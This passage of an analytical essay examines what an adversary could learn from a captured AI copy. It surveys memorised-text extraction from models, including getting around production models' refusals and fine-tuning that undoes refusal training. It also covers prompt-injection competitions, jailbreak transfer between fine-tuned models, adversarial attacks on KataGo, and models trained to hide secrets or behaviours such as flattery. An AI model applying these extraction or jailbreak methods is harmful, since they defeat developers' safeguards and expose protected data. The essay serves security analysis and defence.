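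The owner can quickly rewrite the instructions and disconnect the tools, but the captor will still have read the instructions and seen the list of tools. Even that list can be revealing. If the copy had access to a database of submarine sightings, the captor would learn that the owner kept one, much as North Korea could learn American priorities from the collection requirements aboard the *Pueblo*.

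Weights take the longest to replace because the owner has to repeat at least part of the training. Replacing them also doesn't protect facts stored in the captured copy. If the captor can recover the location of a fuel depot from the weights, the owner has to move the depot.

### Stolen agent files and recovered drones

A thief has already taken most of the items in the table, but not the weights, from a private user. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock found a case in which an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other valuable files, took the working files of an AI assistant called OpenClaw. The malware may have been looking only for ordinary passwords and picked up the assistant's files by accident.

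One stolen token could let an attacker connect to the victim's assistant over the internet, if the right port was open, or send it requests while posing as the victim's own software. The thief also got a private key for the victim's device. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*, the key could apparently let someone get past checks for trusted devices and open encrypted logs or connected cloud services.

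The assistant's instructions, in a file called soul.md, told it to be bold about reading, organising and learning from the user's material. Hudson Rock inferred from these instructions that the stolen memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. The firm's warning about a total takeover of the victim's digital identity came from an automated assessment by its own AI system. The victim could cancel the token and the key as soon as he learned of the theft, but he could do nothing about any messages the thief had already read.

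Armies have recovered AI hardware too. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian strike drone used on the Sumy front. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's claim that the drone can use AI to search for and select targets on its own. The drone runs on a Chinese minicomputer with an NVIDIA processor module. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* adds that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with terrain photographs loaded before the flight. The article also lists a solid-state drive among the parts. Any photographs that survived a crash might show where the operators meant to send the drone.

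The weights of a drone's targeting model could be useful to a captor, even though they would not contain war plans. He could show the model pictures of his own vehicles to find out how good it was and which ones it failed to recognise. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, which has a picture of a recovered V2U, is cautious about the drone's autonomy because so much depends on how well the Russians trained its models. Ukraine published a list of the V2U's parts and their suppliers. If it also recovered working weights, it had good reason not to say so, because Russia could have retrained the model in response.

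There seems to be no public case of a state extracting strategic secrets from a captured AI agent. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because states can keep such captures secret, as the British did with U-110 even after the war. For now, the best evidence on what can be extracted from a model's weights comes from experiments, many of them with copyrighted books.

### Books stored in the weights

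Researchers have known since at least 2021 that language models can repeat passages from their training text. Authors suing AI companies argue that the models contain copies of their books, while the companies say the models contain only statistical patterns. A captor would similarly want to know whether a captured model contains copies of any secret documents it was trained on.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

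The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would get all fifty right only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing all fifty tokens correctly, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. This test is stricter than it may appear. In a novel published after the models' training had ended, no passage reached one chance in a thousand trillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

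Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. About 43 per cent of the Harry Potter text was in continuations that the model would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the figure was 0.12 per cent. An assessor would have learned almost nothing about either book from the average for random passages from the whole collection, which was about 0.6 per cent.

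Cooper and colleagues then had the model write out the Harry Potter book from the beginning. They supplied "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a short program to feed the model's output back to it. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program added the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

Repetition seems to explain some of the differences between books. Several models had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing quotations that appear all over the internet. A standing order copied into hundreds of documents would therefore be at greater risk than a secret report that occurred once in the training data, which might leave no recoverable text. Model size also matters, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much more than the smaller 8B version.

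A captor could also extract more of a text if he already had some of it. With 50 tokens of text to start from, the researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens, nearly 80 per cent. A captor who had part of a torn document might be able to use the model to recover some of the rest. If the owner's reports always opened the same way, the captor might also guess the opening, much as Hut 8 guessed the first words of German weather reports.

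Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private and add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, after getting around the refusals of two of them. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, their best results were:

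| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. This book was also unusually easy to recover. Most of their experiments recovered no more than a tenth of the text, and GPT-4.1 always eventually refused to continue.

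These researchers could only send requests and read the replies. A captor with the weights could also remove the filters around the model, see the probabilities it calculated, and query it as often as his computers allowed without anyone noticing.

### Refusals do not erase anything

Companies train their models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that this training leaves the text in the model, whereas zeroizing a cipher machine erases its keys.

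Researchers fine-tuned three models, training the finished models further on a small set of examples, to expand plot summaries into full passages. The examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from books by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no exact run longer than 26 words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

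Those percentages exaggerate what a captor could use. Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of at least five words and pooled the results of 100 attempts at each passage. On average, these runs covered about 49 per cent of a book by another author, but more than three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up about 6 per cent of the matched text, or roughly 3 per cent of the average book. A captor without the original would struggle to tell which fragments were genuine. But there were exceptions, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

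Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the models' original training data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Computer-generated stories had little effect. This suggests that the models were not merely learning how to expand a summary, because the generated stories should then have helped more.

A test on Llama 3.1 405B was more direct, because Meta had released its weights from before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced text from the books, but the later one reproduced hardly any until fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of it back.

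The summaries came from the books themselves, and a captor could not summarise a secret document he had never seen. But a rough guess at its subject might sometimes be enough, since one passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different prompts from across the novel.

### The Claude document

Developers usually train a model first on an enormous collection of general text, then on much smaller sets of material that shape its behaviour and skills. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss recovered a document from this later training without access to the weights.

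Weiss was trying out Claude Opus 4.5, a newly released model from the AI company Anthropic, and looking at how it described its system message, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation. Some answers included a section called "soul_overview". Earlier Claude models had made up such sections, so he generated the answer ten more times. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes his finding that the only change was one dropped parenthesis. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used this text to train the model's personality, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was genuine.

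Anthropic published a full version on 21 January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. According to a note accompanying Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* on a discussion site, the published version contains almost everything in the recovered document but is more than twice as long. Much of the extra text was new, so the difference in length does not measure how much Weiss missed.

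The document described the values and behaviour Anthropic wanted from the model, which could help an opponent predict what other copies would do. The stolen OpenClaw file contained similar instructions. Its owner could rewrite that file in minutes, but Anthropic would have had to retrain the model to remove what Weiss had found.

A larger experiment suggests that the Claude document was not a fluke. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, whose makers have published all its training data. They gave the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Many of the million samples they collected closely matched examples from its later training. Ordinary users of commercial models cannot usually control this formatting, but a captor with the weights could.

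The researchers found almost no matches when they compared the wording, but at least ten times as many when they compared the meaning. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the correct answer but changed four of the five options. A captor would have learned what sort of questions the owner had used, but if the numbers had been radio frequencies, most of them would have been wrong.

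Barbero and colleagues also trained another model on the extracted material, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. A captor could therefore use a copy to imitate the owner's training, even without finding any secrets in it.

These results should worry an armed force that trains a public model further on its own secret documents, because material from this later stage of training seems fairly easy to recover. But neither case involved facts scattered across many reports, which would probably be harder to extract than one document or a set of standard exercises.

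### Facts a model was trained to hide

An intelligence officer often wants a fact and does not care about the wording. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while concealing it:

- One gave hints about a secret word but never said it.
- Another followed an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences, without revealing what the instruction was.
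- The last gave advice suited to a woman, or in other versions a man, but denied having any information about the user's sex.

A smaller model acted as the investigator and tried to guess the secret. With the best methods, it guessed the encoded instruction and the user's sex correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. In one of these methods, the researchers wrote the first few words of the target model's answer and let it finish the sentence. The secret word was harder to guess. Direct questions mostly failed, but asking for the word in another language worked notably better.

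They also examined the models' internal calculations while the models answered. This often helped the investigator, but less than the best questioning methods did. A few months earlier, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had described a smaller test in which both approaches recovered a secret word.

The training data never contained the secret word or stated the user's sex. The models learned both from examples that were consistent with them. An owner who blacks out a submarine's name throughout the training documents therefore cannot be certain that the name is safe from recovery.

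But the tests were much easier than a real investigation. The secrets were simple and planted, and the investigator knew what kind to look for. When the secret was the user's sex, there were only two possible answers, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

In *AuditBench* (2026), a more open test, an AI agent had to work out what hidden behaviour researchers had trained into a model, such as flattering users or deferring to them. Tools for examining the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with one group of models, but left it at about 34 per cent with another. The best tools for questioning the models did better than these. The hidden behaviours were habits rather than military facts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a captor might achieve, but the results suggest that having the weights does not reveal everything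 in them.

### Questioning a copy and questioning a crew

The North Koreans questioned the *Pueblo*'s crew for eleven months. Someone who captured an AI copy could question a thousand instances of it at once, and could restart an instance after every question. A prisoner can learn from his captors' questions what they already know and adjust his story, but a restarted instance would have no record of the earlier questions unless the captor left one in its memory files.

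Agreement among instances of a captured model would be weaker evidence than agreement among prisoners, because prisoners have separate memories, while instances with the same weights can all repeat the same mistake. Weiss got the same text ten times, which was good evidence that the model was not improvising, but only Askell's confirmation settled that the document was real. Agreement between different companies' models may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that the three models they tested had memorised much the same parts of the same books, probably because the companies had used the same training material.

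Invented answers would be a serious problem for a captor. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a fluent scene with the right characters in the right forest, but none of it counted as text from the book. The researchers could check this because they had the book. A captor who asked for a secret operations order might get an equally convincing but made-up plan with real unit names, and would probably have no original to check it against.

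The North Koreans used captured manuals to test what the *Pueblo*'s technicians told them. A captor could similarly check an AI model's output against the files stored with it. The files and the weights would then be more useful together than separately, as a cipher machine and its keys are.

He could also use the weights to check a document from another source. If he bought a supposed war plan from a spy, he could calculate the probability the model assigned to its exact wording. A high probability for a long, unusual passage would be strong evidence that the text had been in the training data. A low probability would be little evidence that it had not been, since most of the books Cooper and colleagues tested had left almost no trace.

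A copy contains only what its owner trained it on or gave it, and what it has recorded since. The *Pueblo*'s crew could describe other listening stations because they had worked there, but a copy would contain such information only if someone had put it in the training material or files. A careful owner can therefore limit what a captured copy reveals, though the training material may cover far more than one mission requires, as the EP-3E's papers did.

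The owner could also assess the damage better than the NSA could after the capture of the *Pueblo*, when it had to rely on what the crew remembered of their interrogations. An AI copy's owner normally keeps identical weights and can test them with the captor's likely questions on the day of the loss. He would need an up-to-date backup to do the same for the copy's memory and files. These tests can only establish the minimum damage, because the captor can keep the weights for years and try methods that nobody had thought of when he seized them.

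## What one captured AI copy reveals about the others

North Korea's capture of the *Pueblo* revealed little about how another American ship's captain would react to an attack, because he was a different man. Copies of an AI system differ much less, and an owner may run thousands of them on the same weights. A captor who holds one copy can put it in a situation he plans to create, watch what it does, and expect the others to do much the same. He can repeat the test in private before he acts against any of them.

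*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games of this kind, in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move in advance. A captor would pay for the capture and some computer time.

### How far the prediction holds

The captor knows only one copy's instructions, and other copies may have different ones. Owners also revise them. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 successive versions of the instructions that Anthropic has published for its Claude Sonnet models, and found that each revision added or removed about 1,300 words on average. A copy that has spent six months working with one naval base will also have notes in its memory that the captured copy lacks, and these may affect what it does.

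Even two copies with the same instructions and memory can act differently, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. If the captured copy retaliates in 700 of 1,000 trials, the captor can estimate the chance of retaliation to within about three percentage points, but can't tell whether a particular copy will retaliate on a given occasion.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to take control of AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agents would read. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, but attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

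The captor's knowledge also goes out of date when the owner updates the model. An update can make a model easier or harder to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one new version resisted attack markedly better than its predecessor, but the next version lost most of that gain.

### The weakness in KataGo

The clearest early evidence that a private copy helps an attacker comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They could run the program and have its neural network evaluate any position, but they did not use its weights directly. A captor could get the same access without special tools.

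Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. A Go program normally plans ahead as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary in the lead. Training it took about 20 days' work by one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

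They repeated the procedure against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far better than any human. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It was otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs could beat.

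The researchers used the copy to find the trick, but using the trick did not require a copy. One of them, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a KataGo bot on a public server. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. A captor's automated search might similarly find a weakness that years of ordinary use of an AI system had not revealed.

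KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary was losing nearly every game to the newest version. The researchers then trained the adversary further against that version, and it won 47 per cent of games by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They examined KataGo after it had had more training on ring positions. They also put it through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo trained against it. Finally, they trained a new Go program from scratch with a different type of network. The table gives the share of games each program lost:

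| Repair | To older attacks | To a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% |
| New type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attacks on the first two programs needed 8 per cent and less than 5 per cent, respectively, of the computing spent on the defended program. But the repairs made KataGo harder to beat when it searched for longer. The attack that beat the nine-round program 81 per cent of the time won only 4 per cent of games when that program searched eight times as much.

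The last column overstates what a captor could do after an update, because the researchers trained each new attack against the repaired program, which a captor with only the old copy could not do. If he reused an attack prepared on the old copy, the middle column would be a better guide. The ring adversary also did badly against two other Go programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

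A captor who understood why an attack worked could do better. Human players who had learned the idea behind the ring attack adapted it to both of those programs and several others.

### Attacks on updated and related models

A captor can attack a language model in more ways than a Go board allows. Owners also often update language models by fine-tuning them instead of training new ones. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, took eight models with public weights and fine-tuned five versions of each for tasks such as mathematics and programming. They then looked for prompts that would make these versions answer harmful requests.

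They tried one standard automated method with different amounts of access. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these success rates:

| What the attacker had | Success against the fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|
| Only unrelated models | 13% |
| The original model | 22% |
| The fine-tuned version itself | 50% |

The bottom row applies to someone who has captured a copy and attacks any other copy with the same weights. If the owner then fine-tuned the remaining copies, the middle row would apply, and the captor would still do better than an outsider. But Tan and colleagues also designed a method for an attacker who has the original model, and it succeeded 63 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The methods they tested that did not use the original model succeeded 0 to 40 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore protect the other copies very little, although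 the experiment used only small models and larger ones might behave differently.

A new generation of a model seems to offer more protection. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on more models. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were collected for having beaten the older model. Still, some worked on Gemini 3 Pro even though nobody had attacked it in the competition.

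Attacks that beat well-defended models were the most likely to work on others. Only 44 attacks in the collection had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A captor who found a weakness in a well-defended model might be able to use it against other companies' models too.

What carries over depends partly on whether the attacker changes a model's input or its internal calculations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them using a set of weights, w:

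f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network holds the same information as the first, but its list of internal numbers has been transformed by a rotation Q. An input that misleads one network also misleads the other, because they give the same output for every input. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. When δ is chosen to do the most damage to the first network and Q is random, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/πH) times that on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. For H = 4,096, that is just over 1 per cent.

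The researchers found a similar pattern in real image classifiers and language models. Knowing a captured model's internal workings in detail would therefore be of limited use against a separately trained one, but a misleading email might still work. Misleading inputs also carry over less well as networks become less alike. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), their success rate fell from 98 per cent to 33 and then to 5 as the networks' internal arrangements diverged.

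### A secret threshold

A captor may also want to know how far he can go before the other copies fight back. In an example with invented numbers, an AI system guards something valuable. An attacker can seize any amount of it, x, from 0 to 100, and gains x by doing so. If x exceeds a secret threshold, the system retaliates, inflicting a loss of 200. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

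If the attacker does not know the threshold, the chance that a seizure of x will exceed it is x/100. His expected gain is therefore:

x − 200 × (x/100) = x − 2x = −x

He expects to lose by taking anything, so he takes nothing.

Now suppose training has fixed the same threshold in every copy, and the attacker captures one. He stages a seizure of 50. If the copy retaliates, he restarts it and tries 25; otherwise, he tries 75. Seven trials locate the threshold to within one unit, and more locate it as precisely as he likes. He then seizes exactly that amount from the owner without retaliation, gaining 50 on average.

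He would do nearly as well with a less accurate prediction. If the other copies have slightly different instructions, for example, he may only be able to place their threshold within a range ten units wide. His best choice is then to take the lowest amount in that range, because each extra unit would make retaliation ten percentage points more likely, an expected loss of 20. He still gains about 45 on average.

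Secrecy works here because retaliation would hurt the attacker so much. If he would lose only 80 from it, he would expect to gain x − 0.8x, or 0.2x, so he would seize the full 100 even without knowing the threshold.

### When the owner gains from disclosure

An owner can also lose by keeping his intentions secret, if the attacker thinks the threat of retaliation is a bluff. Suppose the system will retaliate against any seizure, but the attacker thinks the chance is only one in four. He expects to gain 100 by taking everything and to lose 50 on average to retaliation, so he attacks. The system retaliates, and he ends up with a net loss of 100. If he had first captured a copy and tested it, he would have found that the threat was real and left the system alone.

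Programs that can read each other may also be able to cooperate where people could not trust each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed this for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

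In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to play for him, and the programs can read each other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, his opponent's program defects and he gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that in other games, too, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others tried to punish him.

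The arrangement is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their texts differ by even one character. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a more robust program in *Robust program equilibrium*. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts, and so respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

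Each of Tennenholtz's players reads the program that will actually play against him. A captor reads only one copy, and he knows that the owner may since have changed the others. Updating them to protect a secret threshold therefore also gives the captor a reason to doubt any threat he found. To keep the threat believable, the owner might have to let the other side inspect the new version.

### Keeping the threshold outside the copy

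Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that the owner could still deter an attacker who has captured a copy by letting him learn the rule but keeping the threshold secret. The weights and instructions would contain only the rule that the copy retaliates above a random threshold between 0 and 100. A random source at the owner's headquarters would draw a new threshold for each incident and send it to the copy once the incident had begun. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this sort of problem, in which a player can simulate an opponent but cannot predict its random choices.

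In the example, the remedy works completely. The captor can learn the range and confirm that the copy retaliates, but he can't work out the next threshold from either. He expects to lose x again, so he takes nothing.

The owner has to draw a new number each time. If he kept one secret number for all incidents, an attacker could seize 10 as a test. He would have a nine in ten chance of getting away with it, and would then know that he could safely seize 10 again. If he stopped after any retaliation, he would expect to be ahead by the third seizure:

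0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (10 − 200) = 27 − 19 = 8

With a new number each time, he expects to lose 10 on every attempt.

The scheme has disadvantages. Somebody who seizes 10 by mistake has a one in ten chance of suffering the full retaliation. The copy also needs a secure connection to headquarters, which an attacker might jam. To prepare for jamming, the owner could store a supply of future thresholds on each copy, but a captor would then get them, as North Korea got the *Pueblo*'s keys for February and March. If each copy had its own supply, the captor would learn nothing about the other copies' thresholds.

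A secret kept outside the AI copy protects only the decisions that depend on it. KataGo lost its ring of stones because it misjudged the position, not because an opponent had guessed a secret number. Similarly, a copy that failed to recognise a seizure would never request the secret threshold. The secret also wouldn't protect any facts the captor could extract from the weights.

Choosing among several defences at random may not help much either, if they share a weakness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested methods of cleaning up images to remove tiny changes made to fool a classifier. Attacks they prepared using one method succeeded against eight others about 80 per cent of the time on average, so an owner who switched among those eight at random would have gained little.

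Training several models to resist attack can leave them vulnerable to the same attacks. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), image classifiers trained this way came to rely on similar features, so attacks prepared on one worked well on the others.

### Replacing the weights

If the weakness is in the weights, the owner has to change them, which costs far more than changing a key. The United States replaced the EP-3E's exposed communications keys within 15 hours. Training the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2022 took more than 15,000 GPU-days, or about 41 years on one GPU, and large language models need much more. An owner can shorten the wait by using thousands of GPUs at once, but still has to pay for all the computing.

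A new key also gives more certain protection than a new model. The owner chooses the key at random, so the old one doesn't help anyone find it. A new model may learn the same mistakes as the old one if the owner trains it in a similar way. The Go program with the new type of network had never trained on KataGo's games, yet it had the same weakness to rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because each program learned only by playing against itself.

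An owner might save money by training a captured model's replacement to imitate the old model's answers, but *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that this kind of training made attacks carry over more often between the two models.

Training the existing model against a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The owner can search his own copy of the weights, but he may not find the weakness the captor finds. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained did not use rings. It won 91 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's extra training on rings had not prepared it for that.
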